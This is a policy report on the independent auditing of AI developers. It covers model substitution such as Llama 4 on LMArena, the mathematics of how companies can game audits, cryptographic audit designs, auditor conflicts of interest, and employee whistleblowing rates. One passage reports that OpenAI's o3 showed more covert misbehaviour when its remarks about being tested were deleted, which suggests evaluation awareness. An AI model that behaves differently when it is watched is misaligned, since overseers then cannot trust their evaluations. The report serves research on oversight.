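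Regulators then changed how they tested. On 25 September, CARB told all manufacturers that it would immediately start testing for defeat devices. A letter from CARB (2015) to Volkswagen shows that by 2 November the agency had found evidence of one in the company's 3.0-litre cars too. Volkswagen then told the EPA that all its 3.0-litre diesels sold in America since 2009 had the device. The regulators had found in about five weeks what routine certification had missed for years, although by then they knew which company to suspect.

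Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies in 2017. The Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty* lists them as a conspiracy that included misleading regulators and customers, obstruction of justice by destroying documents, and importing cars with false statements about their emissions. According to the department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, the company agreed to pay $2.8 billion in criminal penalties and $1.5 billion in civil penalties and to accept an independent monitor, and prosecutors indicted six executives and employees. Volkswagen had already reached a $15 billion settlement with environmental authorities and car owners.

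The $69,000 study worked because anyone can get a car and drive it on a public road. Outsiders have no similar way to test a model that only a developer's staff use, so a developer that showed auditors a different system would be less likely to be caught.

### Llama 4 on LMArena

The clearest public case of substitution in AI involves a leaderboard. On LMArena, users type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site ranks models by these votes. The votes don't measure safety, and the site doesn't check whether companies keep their safety commitments. But readers of a leaderboard, like readers of an audit report, assume that the model that was scored is the one they can use.

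In April 2025 Meta released the model Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, which put it in second place. Meta's announcement attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", which people could not download. When LMArena later added the downloadable version, it ranked about 32nd.

LMArena said that Meta's interpretation of its policy was not what it expected from model providers, and that Meta should have made clearer that the experimental model was customised to appeal to human voters. LMArena updated its policies and published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons so that people could judge the answers themselves. Meta replied that it experiments with many custom variants and that this one was optimised for chat. It also denied a separate accusation that it had trained its models on benchmark test sets. Meta concealed less than Volkswagen did, because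 it had disclosed that the model was "experimental", but many readers would have taken the score to describe the released model.

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on LMArena before releasing Llama 4. LMArena allowed some companies to test several unreleased models and publish only the scores they liked. If all 27 variants were equally good and the random error in each score had a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would, by chance, be about 20 points too high on average. The paper also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of LMArena's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had received about 30% between them. That data could help a company tune its models to voters' tastes.

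LMArena disputed some of the paper's figures and rejected the charge of unfairness, arguing that a company that submits more models for testing does no wrong to one that submits fewer. Several of the paper's contributors worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta, though that does not make their count wrong. New votes after a release would gradually remove the effect of luck from a score. They would not have helped with Maverick, because Meta released a different model from the one people had voted on.

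### What a finite set of questions can prove

An auditor who tests a model remotely sees only its answers to her questions. Researchers have worked out how much those answers can guarantee if the company is willing to deceive. Most of their results concern the fairness of classifiers, models that sort cases into categories, such as loan applications to approve or reject. The usual measure of fairness is the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups' approval rates.

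Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, study a company that replaces its model after the audit. The new model must give the same answers to the auditor's questions, because she could ask them again, but it can answer anything else differently. If the company's models are flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers, a decision on one applicant tells the auditor nothing about the next. The range of gaps that remain possible after the audit is then

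2 − (share of group A checked + share of group B checked)

Before the audit, the gap can lie anywhere from −1 to +1, a range of 2. If the auditor checks 10% of each group, the range shrinks only to 1.8. Choosing the questions cleverly does not narrow it further, because any random sample with the same share of each group gives the same guarantee. Godinot and colleagues also tested four families of models on three datasets and found that more flexible models gave the company more room to game the audit, though the effect was much weaker on the dataset of criminal defendants.

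If the company keeps the same model, auditors can estimate the gap quite well with a few hundred random questions, but the results guarantee nothing about a replacement model.

Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much worse a company could make its model after passing. If the auditor checks B applicants, the company can widen the gap by at least

(N − B) / s

where N is the number of applicants whose decisions the company could change to widen the gap, and s is the size of the larger group. Take 1,000 applicants in two groups of 500, with half of each group approved. The company could widen the gap by approving the 250 rejected applicants in one group and rejecting the 250 approved applicants in the other, so N is 500. If the auditor checks 100 of these people, the company can still change the other 400 decisions and produce approval rates of 90% and 10%.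 Even 400 checks leave room for a gap of 20 percentage points.

The bound allows for an auditor who picks the most useful cases to check. It also assumes that the company can change every unchecked answer at will, which favors the company. When Verma and colleagues tested this with real classifiers, the gap grew by less than the bound allows. More checks reduced the manipulation but did not eliminate it.

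The basic problem also applies to language models and is probably worse. People can send a language model a practically unlimited number of different requests, so any audit covers a tiny share of them. Asking the same question again is also a weaker check, because a language model may give a different answer even if nobody has changed it. The formulas do not apply to language models, because they need a fixed list of cases and yes-or-no answers.

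These are worst-case results. They don't show that companies make such swaps, and few companies would want the largest possible gap for its own sake. A developer is more likely to replace an audited model with one that is cheaper to run or refuses less often, without trying to preserve the audited answers. An auditor who repeated her old questions would have a fair chance of noticing the change.

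### Questions the company cannot anticipate

The company may instead keep its model and falsify the answers it gives the auditor. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) examines whether an auditor can detect this if she already knows some of the right answers. Suppose she has 1,000 social media posts that experts have sorted into harmful and harmless. A company that changes its answers to look fair will usually get more posts wrong, and the auditor can flag the company if its errors exceed a limit.

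The auditor has to keep the posts secret, because a company that knows what she expects can choose answers that are both fair enough and accurate enough to pass. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove this for any expectations the company knows, provided at least one set of answers would satisfy both tests. They also assume that an honest company always stays within the auditor's error limit. In practice, an honest company with an unusual model might exceed it, so a strict limit could lead the auditor to accuse that company falsely.

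The experiments used census data on employment and photographs of celebrities. Companies could typically hide a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues then tested whether increasing the number of questions from 100 to 5,000 would prevent this. It did when the task was to recognise smiles, but in the other cases they show, the company could still hide part of the gap. Smiles are easy to recognise, so honest models all make about the same small number of errors, and a few extra errors are noticeable. Honest models vary more on harder tasks, so the auditor has to tolerate more errors, and a dishonest company can hide its changes among them.

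An auditor of language models could use secret questions that have a clear right response, such as maths problems or requests the model should refuse. Secret questions would help much less with open-ended advice, where good answers differ. The company may have a copy of any question sent to its servers, so the auditor needs a steady supply of new ones.

Godinot and colleagues (2026) propose hiding from the company which of its answers the auditor will check. The auditor and the company first agree on a large set of candidate questions. The company answers all of them and locks in the answers cryptographically so that it cannot change them later. The auditor then reads a random subset through private information retrieval, a technique for fetching entries from a database without its owner learning which ones. A company that knew the exact questions would need to falsify very few answers. In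 an ordinary audit with 400 questions split evenly between two groups, changing two answers is enough to hide a one-percentage-point gap.

Under the new method the company can still lie, but it has to lie across the whole candidate set. To catch it, the auditor mixes in canaries, which are questions whose true answers she already has, perhaps from the public version of the service. The chance that at least one canary exposes the company is

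1 − (1 − q × m/n)^k

where m is the number of falsified answers among n, k is the number of canaries, and q is the chance that the company fails to recognise a canary. The table shows results for 50 canaries and a company that wants to hide half of its gap. The auditor reads the same number of answers in both kinds of audit.

| Data | Falsified answers, ordinary audit | Falsified answers, hidden questions | Detection, ordinary audit | Detection, hidden questions |
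|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal defendants, by race | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| Credit card customers, by gender | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech, by language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

Hiding the questions roughly doubled the chance of detection where that chance had been low, but doubling 1.5% gives only about 3%. The hate speech model had a very small gap and one of its language groups was small, so the company needed few lies. Godinot and colleagues call the method a proof of concept. These percentages come from putting the datasets' figures into the formulas, and nobody has tried the method on a company that was lying.

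The cryptography adds little delay. Retrieving an answer took between about a millisecond and four seconds, depending on the size of the database. The company has to answer more questions than the auditor reads, and in these experiments it answered twice as many. That would add little expense for short questions to a language model, but some tests of AI agents run for hours, and running twice as many could be expensive. The method also needs a score that each answer can shift only by a known amount, so it would be better suited to checking whether a model refused a request than to judging whether its advice was good.

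Because it knows the candidate set, a determined company could also game the audit by making the model behave well on those questions and neglecting all others. The set therefore has to resemble what real users ask. Locking in the answers also doesn't prove that they came from the model customers use, and the auditor can check this only with her canaries.

### Tying the audit to the system in use

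The easiest way to identify a model is by its hash, a short string that a program computes from a file and that changes if anyone alters the file. An auditor can record the hash of the weights she tested and compare it months later with the hash of the weights in use. If LMArena had required a hash from Meta and published it, anyone who downloaded Maverick could have seen that it was not the model on the leaderboard.

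The auditor should also fingerprint the filters, tools, standing instructions and permissions, since the company can change any of these without touching the weights. She then needs evidence that the company's servers run those files. Secure hardware can certify which software a machine has loaded, but Godinot and colleagues point out that everyone then has to trust the hardware's manufacturer. They also discuss zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove a statement about its model without revealing the model. These proofs offer strong guarantees, but they require the company's cooperation and can take substantial extra computing.

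Comparing software hashes would not have exposed Volkswagen's cheating, because its cars ran the same software in the laboratory and on the road. A developer could likewise run identical files everywhere, including code that recognises the auditor's account and changes the system's behaviour. To detect this, the auditor needs the equivalent of a road test, which compares behaviour in the audit with behaviour under ordinary conditions.

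Suppose an auditor sends 400 harmful requests through her audit account and 400 through an ordinary one, and the model refuses 95% on the audit account and 85% on the ordinary one. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about four points, so she has good evidence that the two systems differ. If the ordinary account's refusal rate were 93%, she would need more than 2,000 requests on each account to detect the difference reliably. Those requests would still cost little compared with an audit that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. For a model that only staff use, she could take a random sample of real requests from the logs, run them on the audited version and compare the answers with those that staff received. The company would have to let her read its employees' requests, which may contain trade secrets.

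Evaluators cannot see some differences without deeper access. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, argues that outside evaluators need at least the model's raw written reasoning, its activations (the numbers inside the model as it produces an answer), versions with fewer safeguards, and the ability to train it further. One reason is that models may recognise when they are being tested. When researchers deleted remarks about being tested from the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. An evaluator who can only send requests and read replies could not run that experiment.

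Apollo Research also proposes parity, meaning that outsiders should get access equivalent to what a company's own evaluators used, unless the company can show that outsiders don't need it. Parity would make it riskier for a company to present selective evidence, because outsiders could repeat an internal test instead of relying on the company's summary. Apollo Research sells this kind of evaluation and would benefit from wider access, but its argument about the o3 experiment doesn't depend on that. The main drawback is security, since each additional person with access to a model's internals could leak them or have their account stolen by a spy. Apollo Research suggests using isolated test environments, but someone would have to build them.

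Evaluators need time as well as access. METR reported in April 2025 that it had tested OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in a relatively short time and with simple tools, and that more effort might well have brought out higher performance. An evaluator working under such limits can report what she found, but has a weaker basis for saying what a model cannot do. Even with unlimited time and full access, she learns little about the product if the company has given her a different model to test.

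An audit also goes out of date when the company updates the system. At Brundage and colleagues' lowest estimate of $300,000 for a basic audit, a developer that changed its system every week would spend almost $16 million a year auditing every version. It would be more realistic to run an automatic comparison after each change and repeat the full audit only when the results move by more than an agreed amount, or when the company replaces the weights or gives the model new permissions. Each version should be compared with the last one that had a full audit. If each version is compared only with the one before it and the agreed limit is two percentage points, a company could lower its refusal rate by 1.5 points in each of ten updates, a total of 15 points, without triggering an audit.

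## Auditors who depend on the company they audit

An auditor can examine the right system on a random day and still report too little, because her firm wants the company's business next year. Suppose she checks forty internal deployments and finds that in three of them the developer gave staff a new model before testing it. She could call this a material breach of the safety framework or "isolated delays in documentation". Both descriptions are defensible, but the developer would much prefer the second. If she keeps settling close calls in the developer's favour, her report can mislead readers without anyone having bribed her.

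### How dependence softens a report

The value of repeat business can far exceed the profit on a single audit. Suppose an audit firm makes a profit of $200,000 a year from one developer, which has a 90% chance of renewing the contract each year. A renewed contract lasts ten years on average, so each renewal is worth about $2 million. If a harsh report cuts the chance of renewal to 60%, it costs the firm about $600,000, or three years' profit from that client. Leaving out findings could damage the firm's reputation if outsiders learned of it, but they often have no way to do so. A rule against paying more for a good result does not remove the pressure, because the developer can still reward the firm by renewing its contract.

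An evaluator that charges nothing can still depend on the developer for access. If its research requires early use of unreleased models, the developer can punish a critical report by giving the next model to another evaluator instead. Employee-like access, such as METR's at Anthropic, would be even harder to replace.

Developers also influence what the public reads. Brundage and colleagues note that auditors usually get access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see, and that public information seldom reveals whether someone softened or withheld a negative finding. Withholding can mislead even when every auditor is honest. If three auditors each have an independent 50% chance of missing a serious problem, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one of them writes a clean report, and the developer can publish only that report.

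Staff who move between auditor and developer create a subtler conflict of interest. An auditor who hopes to work for the developer next year has a reason not to antagonize the people who might hire her. If she left the developer last year, she may be reviewing decisions she helped make or judging her friends' work. She may also be the person who best understands the systems, in which case excluding her would weaken the audit.

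### The Gujarat audit experiment

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year test of a remedy in Gujarat, the Indian state where the same researchers also ran the trial of extra factory inspections. Under the usual arrangement, an industrial plant chose and paid a private auditor to measure its pollution.

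The usual arrangement produced largely false reports. Auditors systematically recorded emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher. They reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in the air, while independent measurements showed that 59% did.

Readings that cluster just below a limit are a warning sign. If the limit is 150 units and plants vary naturally, roughly as many readings should fall just above 150 as just below it. A cluster of readings at 145 suggests that somebody chose the number. A reviewer of AI audits could look for test scores that repeatedly fall just under the threshold for stronger safeguards, although a handful of developers would produce too few scores to prove much.

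The experiment covered 473 plants, and the researchers changed the arrangement in four ways for about half of them. They assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not pick a lenient one. They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, so a plant could not withhold the money. They sent other technicians to repeat a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for readings that matched the repeat measurements.

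Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, which would move a plant from the middle of the range to about the 42nd percentile if pollution readings followed a bell curve. The improvement was modest, but the researchers had changed only the rules for auditors. The plants presumably cleaned up because they expected the regulator to see accurate figures and act on them.

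These results cannot show which of the four changes produced them, because the treated plants got all four together. Separating the effects completely would require 16 groups, one for each combination of changes, with only about 30 plants in each. Comparing the second year with the first does not isolate the effect of the accuracy bonus either, because by then everyone also had a year's experience of the other changes.

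The four changes may well depend on each other. An auditor assigned to a plant by a computer has little reason to please its owners, but he can still save a day's work by copying last year's figures. Repeat measurements would expose him, but they might not change his behaviour if nobody penalised him for being wrong. A government that adopts only one of the changes therefore cannot count on getting the same results as Gujarat.

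The experiment applies best to AI audits that produce numerical results. A second evaluator can rerun a sample of the tests for dangerous abilities, much as the technicians returned to the chimneys. If costs rise in proportion, repeating a fifth of a $1 million audit would add about $200,000. Interviews are harder to repeat, because by the second one staff will have thought about their answers and perhaps discussed them with a lawyer.

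### What factory auditors write down

In 2012, a fire at a factory in Pakistan killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows. Auditors had certified only weeks earlier that the factory met an international standard for working conditions, though the locked exits and barred windows clearly violated it. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) cites the case as a reason to study what affects the number of violations that auditors record.

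One study used the records of one of the world's largest auditing companies for factory conditions, covering 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The factories mostly made clothes, accessories, electronics and toys for international brands. Auditors checked for violations such as child labour, excessive hours and blocked exits, and recorded an average of 6.5 per audit.

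Short and colleagues compared different audits of the same factory, so permanent differences between factories cannot explain the results. They also adjusted for the number of earlier audits, because factories tend to fix problems over time.

| Feature of the audit | Difference in violations recorded |
|---|---|
| Someone on the team had audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer |
| The factory or its agent paid, instead of the brand | 0.6 fewer |
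| The best-trained auditor had taken one more training course | 0.14 more |
| The team was all female, instead of all male | 0.35 more |
| The team was mixed, instead of all male | Nearly 0.5 more |
| The visit was unannounced | 0.2 more, which could be chance |

The first two rows correspond to drops of 4% and 8% in recorded violations. If the effects multiply, as the statistical model assumes, a returning auditor paid by the factory would record about 12% fewer violations than a new auditor paid by the brand.

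Short and colleagues suggest two reasons why returning auditors record fewer problems. They may have grown friendly with the managers and give them the benefit of the doubt, or they may recheck the problems they found last time and miss new ones. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations. Several managers at auditing firms said that sending the same person back could make the audit faster and cheaper, so a firm has a reason to do it even if nobody wants a more lenient report.

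Rotating only part of a team might not help. The study counted an auditor as returning if even one team member had been there before, so it offers no evidence that partial rotation is enough. An AI developer would probably resist full rotation, since each new team has to learn its systems and gain access to its secrets.

The study's main weakness is that it counts the violations auditors recorded, which nobody checked against actual conditions in the factories. The researchers also did not assign auditors or payers at random. The auditing company chose teams mainly by language and availability, and the brands usually decided who would pay. According to the researchers' interviews, brands did not base that decision on a factory's violation rate. This makes a misleading comparison less likely but does not rule it out. For example, a factory might take more care to fix the problems in its last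 report when it expects the same auditor to return.

In both studies, auditors reported fewer problems when the auditee paid, but the size of the difference varied greatly. One reason is that Short and colleagues compared audit arrangements that differed less. In their data, the brands nearly always decided which factories to audit, and the auditing company needed to keep the brands happy whoever paid a particular bill. In Gujarat, the plants controlled both the choice of auditor and the fee, and the reform also added repeat measurements and bonuses. AI audits are usually closer to Gujarat's, because the developer hires the auditor and there is no equivalent of the brands. AI auditors may still falsify results less often than Gujarat's did, since METR and Apollo Research have scientific reputations to protect, but nobody has measured how accurate their reports are.

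### Who hires the auditor under current rules

Illinois's SB 315 is the first US law to require annual independent compliance audits, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. California and New York already required large developers to publish frameworks and report serious incidents.

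The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. From January 1, 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify, these developers must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they have complied with the law's safety rules, including the duty to follow their own frameworks.

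The developer selects and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor must disclose conflicts of interest and have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. But the law does not require developers to rotate auditors, or auditors to wait before taking a job with the developer. It also does not stop a developer from replacing an auditor whose report it disliked. The $600,000 cost of a harsh report in the earlier example would remain.

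The auditor must receive all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require her to read them on its premises and restrict her from taking notes or copies. Those limits have a clear security purpose, but they make it harder for her to prove later what she saw.

The report goes to the developer first. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state emergency management agency and the attorney general. It may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must normally describe what kind of material it removed and why. The two state offices can ask for access to the report, but the law allows redactions there too, so the developer initially decides which parts of its own audit they read. The developer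 must keep an unredacted copy for as long as the model is deployed plus five years, which would matter if the attorney general later sued.

The law has no separate penalty for misleading the auditor, but it prohibits a large developer from making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. The statement need not be public, so the prohibition could plausibly cover a lie told to an auditor. A developer that hid documents without saying anything false would be harder to penalise. The attorney general might argue that it had failed to obtain the audit the law requires, but no court has tested this. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

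California passed two laws in September 2026 that regulate AI auditors without requiring anyone to hire one. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. McNerney's office, describes SB 813 as a first-in-the-nation framework for independent assessments. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". A developer can choose one and pay it at market rates, without tying payment to the result. These organisations report to the state each year on their methods and on changes in their funding, but SB 813 does not require them to hand over their findings about particular companies. It sets no penalty for developers that avoid assessment or mislead their assessors. The agency can suspend or terminate an organisation's designation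 for reasons such as conflicts of interest or misstatements in its own reports. Developers' main incentive to be audited is that a court may consider the audit as evidence if someone sues over harm from an AI system, although the audit does not settle the case.

The other law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 2029 only registered auditors may sell the audits the law covers, and anyone may report an auditor for misconduct. The auditor delivers the audit report to the company being audited. An auditor who breaks the rules can lose registration and be referred to the attorney general. The summary lists no penalty for a company that deceives the auditor.

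Legislators loosened AB 1405's rules on auditors changing jobs before the bill passed. Earlier versions barred an auditor from joining a company within 12 months of auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed the auditor in the previous 12 months. The final version forbids auditors from seeking or accepting a job with the auditee while they are working on the audit, and from having any interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. An auditor could apparently start negotiating for a job the day after finishing the audit, unless the state decides that the prospect of a job had already compromised it.

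Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and in those cases the developer does not choose who examines it. A developer that refuses access, or gives misleading answers to a formal request for information, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These investigative powers don't guarantee that every developer is audited each year. For more routine testing, companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice agree, with some exceptions, to use independent outside evaluators, whom they generally find themselves.

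The White House Accord of September 2026 is also voluntary. It sets no penalty for a company that breaks a promise in the accord or misleads an auditor hired because of it, but the company could still face one under a state law that covers the same conduct.

Federal law does not appear to have displaced the state rules, although at least one developer has proposed that it should. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and strongly opposes the proposal, says Anthropic privately circulated a draft federal bill that would stop states from requiring independent evaluations, published safety plans or incident reports, and would void most of the main AI laws in California, Illinois and New York. After public criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the draft so that states could set standards for evaluators. Illinois's law lets a developer comply by following a federal law instead, provided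 that the state has designated that law and that it requires audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's own.

### Too few auditors to be strict

Few organisations can competently audit a frontier developer. The work requires people who understand model training, security and corporate records, and many of them have worked for a developer or would like to. If regulators enforce strict independence by excluding everyone with recent ties to a developer, the remaining auditors may not know where to look for problems.

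The factory study gives this objection some support. A team whose best-trained member had taken seven more courses recorded about one more violation per audit, a larger difference than the 0.6 violations associated with who paid. If those figures reflect cause and effect, a well-trained auditor paid by the factory could find more violations than a poorly trained one paid by the brand. Nobody has made the same comparison for AI audits, where the gap in skill between the best and worst candidates could be much wider.

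Some independence rules, though, don't disqualify any auditors. Gujarat's reform kept using private auditors but changed who assigned and paid them and whether anyone checked their work. Regulators could do the same with a short list of AI auditors. Each developer would pay into a common fund according to its size, and a public body would draw an auditor from the list. Even if the list had only four firms, no developer could reward a lenient auditor with next year's contract.

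Random assignment would work less well if some firms were much better than others at particular tasks, because the best security auditor might be sent to test for biological risks. The public body could instead draw auditors separately for each specialism. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors that lack some of the necessary skills should subcontract or form consortia. A small firm that knows only data-centre security could then take part.

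Waiting periods shrink the pool of auditors, but less so if they bar people only from auditing the company they left. With six large developers, an engineer who leaves one could still audit the other five straight away. Excluding former staff is a bigger problem when a developer uses unusual internal tools that only they understand. During the waiting period, a former engineer could still explain the tools to the audit team without judging how her old colleagues had used them.

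Brundage and colleagues call for waiting periods in both directions, mandatory disclosure of financial ties, and standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also want urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. To maintain quality as the number of auditors grows, they propose an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the accountants of American public companies. Such a body could repeat a sample of each auditor's tests, as the technicians did in Gujarat, and withdraw accreditation from firms whose results did not match its own. It would need skilled staff, and at first would have to recruit them from the same small pool as the auditors.

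## How often employees report violations and what fear of retaliation does

The people who worked on a deployment that broke the rules know about it, though an auditor may never look at it. What others learn from them depends on how often witnesses report violations, and published estimates of that rate range from under 10% to 97%. Some of this spread reflects real differences between workplaces and violations, but much of it comes from differences in what researchers counted and what they divided it by.

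### A share of whom?

If 200 of a company's 1,000 employees saw a violation last year and 120 of them told someone about it, the reporting rate, meaning the share of witnesses who reported, is 60%. The same figures also mean that 12% of all staff reported a violation and 8% saw one and kept quiet. If a pollster asked all 1,000 whether fear would stop them from reporting and 300 said yes, a newspaper could write that 30% of staff are too scared to report, although many of those 300 had seen no violation.

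The Ethics & Compliance Initiative (ECI), an American association for people who run corporate ethics programmes, has surveyed employees about misconduct since 1994. ECI's *The State of Ethics & Compliance in the Workplace* (2024), which the accounting firm Deloitte sponsored, covers 2,845 employees of American for-profit companies surveyed online between August 2022 and January 2023. The first three rows below are ECI's figures, and the rest come from multiplying them.

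| Measure | Divided by | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Saw misconduct | All employees | 46% |
| Reported it | Witnesses | 64% |
| Perceived retaliation | People who reported | 49% |
| Saw misconduct and reported it | All employees | 29% |
| Saw misconduct and did not report it | All employees | 17% |
| Reported it and perceived retaliation | All employees | 14% |

The 17% is close to the 19% of employees in EY's *Global Integrity Report* who said they had chosen not to report concerns about misconduct in the last two years. The 19% is a share of all employees, including those who had no concerns, so it doesn't imply that 81% of witnesses report. Among board members, the share with unreported concerns was 43%. Directors may be more reluctant to report than their staff, or they may come across more misconduct, and we can't tell which from the percentage.

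ECI ran the same survey in 42 countries, with 75,495 respondents. Its *2023 Global Business Ethics Survey Report* gives a median country reporting rate of 72%, with Japan at 49% and India at 90%. These rates combine all kinds of misconduct, from bribery to improper hiring, so they are weak evidence of how often people report one particular kind.

### Two reporting rates from one survey

In August and September 2020, ECI surveyed 14,000 employees in ten countries. It asked whether they had seen conduct they thought broke their organisation's standards, and also asked about specific types of misconduct one by one. ECI's *The State of Ethics & Compliance in the Workplace* (2021), which has the same title as the 2024 report, took its international figures from the general question. The 2023 report instead combined the same survey's answers about specific types.

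| Median of ten countries, 2020 | General question | Specific types combined |
|---|---|---|
| Saw misconduct | 33% | 60% |
| Reported it | 81% | 68% |
| Perceived retaliation after reporting | 61% | 46% |

A list probably reminds people of things they would not otherwise have called misconduct, which they tend not to have bothered to report. Among American employees, for example, 40% of those who saw favouritism reported it, compared with 60% of those who saw abusive behaviour. With a list, many more people therefore say they saw misconduct, and a smaller share of them say they reported it.

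The choice of question can reverse a trend. ECI's 2021 report shows the American reporting rate rising from 69% in 2017 to 86% in 2020, while its 2024 report shows the rate falling from 75% to 71% between the same two surveys. Both reports cover employees of for-profit companies, so a change in who was included does not explain the difference.

ECI also changed the answer choices. In 2017, employees could say only whether they had reported what they saw. In 2020, they could say they had reported all, some or none of it, and ECI counted "some" as a yes. ECI acknowledges that this change may account for the rise to 86%. Under the 2020 rule, an engineer who saw ten skipped safety tests and reported only one would count as having reported.

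A survey of AI developers would face the same choices. Few employees might say yes if asked whether they had seen anything unsafe, but more probably would if asked whether they had seen a colleague use a model before its tests were finished or copy weights to an unlisted server. The specific questions are more useful for judging whether a company follows its safety framework, because the auditor can match each one to a commitment. The closest ECI category for comparison with other industries is probably violations of health rules, which 59% of American witnesses in 2020 said they had reported.

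### How many suffer retaliation

Retaliation rates are harder to interpret because surveys record what the reporter perceived. If a manager leaves an engineer out of a planning meeting a week after she reports him, she may mistake an oversight for retaliation, and that mistake inflates the rate. Surveys can also undercount retaliation, because someone who loses a promotion for reporting may never find out why.

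ECI's American figures for retaliation rose from 22% in 2013 to 44% in 2017 and 79% in 2020, but the answer options for this question also changed in 2020. ECI later put the 2020 figure at 66%, from which it dropped to 49%. Some of the 2020 answers are odd. About 92% of top managers who had reported misconduct said they suffered retaliation, compared with 45% of employees who managed nobody. And 19% said someone had damaged their property, the same share that said they had received a poor performance review. Workplaces may have been rougher in 2020 than most people would guess, or some members of the online panel may have answered carelessly.

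In the latest American survey, the five most common forms of retaliation were colleagues ignoring the employee who reported, a supervisor ignoring her, unattractive assignments, verbal abuse from colleagues, and a supervisor leaving her out of decisions. Dismissal was not among them. According to ECI's global report, most retaliation happens within three weeks of an employee reporting a violation. A law against firing whistleblowers does little to stop colleagues from ignoring them, and an investigator would struggle to prove that colleagues had done so.

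The US Merit Systems Protection Board, which protects federal employees against unfair treatment, measures retaliation among a narrower group. Its report *Blowing the Whistle* (2011) compares surveys of federal employees from 1992 and 2010. The share who had seen wrongdoing in the previous year fell from about 18% to about 11%. In both years, roughly a third of those who felt that others had identified them as the source of a report said they had experienced threats or acts of reprisal. The rate among everyone who reported would probably be lower, because people who report without being identified are the least likely to face reprisal.

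### What people say they would do

Many surveys ask people what they would do if they saw a violation, because witnesses are scarce and anyone can answer a hypothetical question. For a recent example, *Trust @Work* (2026), the law firm Outten & Golden commissioned a survey of 1,051 employed American adults in November 2025. Of those surveyed, 22% had witnessed or become aware of illegal or unethical conduct at work, and 33% said fear of negative consequences would prevent them from reporting issues.

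These percentages describe different groups. In a sample of this size, 33% is about 347 people and 22% is about 231, so at least 116 of those who said fear would stop them had witnessed nothing. HCAMag's *HR warned of 'systemic failure' as fear of retaliation remains rampant* nevertheless stated that 33% of the witnesses remain silent out of fear. *Trust @Work* gives no figure for how many witnesses reported what they saw.

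The answers also depended on the wording. When asked about reporting unethical or illegal conduct to management, 73% said they would feel comfortable doing it. Since 73 and 33 add up to 106, at least 6% of respondents said both that they would be comfortable reporting such conduct and that fear would prevent them from reporting "issues at work". Those answers can be consistent, because "issues at work" could include a complaint about the boss's temper, which may feel riskier than a report of fraud.

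Outten & Golden represents employees and whistleblowers against their employers, and its business benefits from public concern about retaliation. In its press release, *National Survey Signals Workplace Ethics Are Near an Inflection Point* (2026), the firm turned the 33% into an unqualified claim that one in three employees would not report misconduct. But a separate polling company ran the survey and weighted the sample, so the numbers are probably sound as a measure of what people say.

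Fear would deter 41% of respondents aged 18 to 34 from reporting, compared with 8% of those aged 65 or over. People close to retirement have less to lose from a ruined career, so the difference may reflect dependence on the job more than age. A 28-year-old AI engineer might be less afraid than the survey suggests if she has several job offers, or more afraid if most of her wealth is in company equity that has not fully vested.

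Far more employees say they would report misconduct than do so when they see it. EY cites a 2024 survey by Ethisphere, a company that assesses corporate ethics programmes, in which 93% of employees said they were willing to report misconduct but only 50% of those who observed it directly had done so. Ethisphere's *2025 E&C Program Trends & Employee Perceptions* (2025), which draws on 1.2 million responses from 98 companies, again found that half of witnesses do not report. Part of the gap may exist because the 93% figure includes employees who never witnessed misconduct. Misconduct is more common in badly run workplaces, where staff may have been less willing to report even before they witnessed any.

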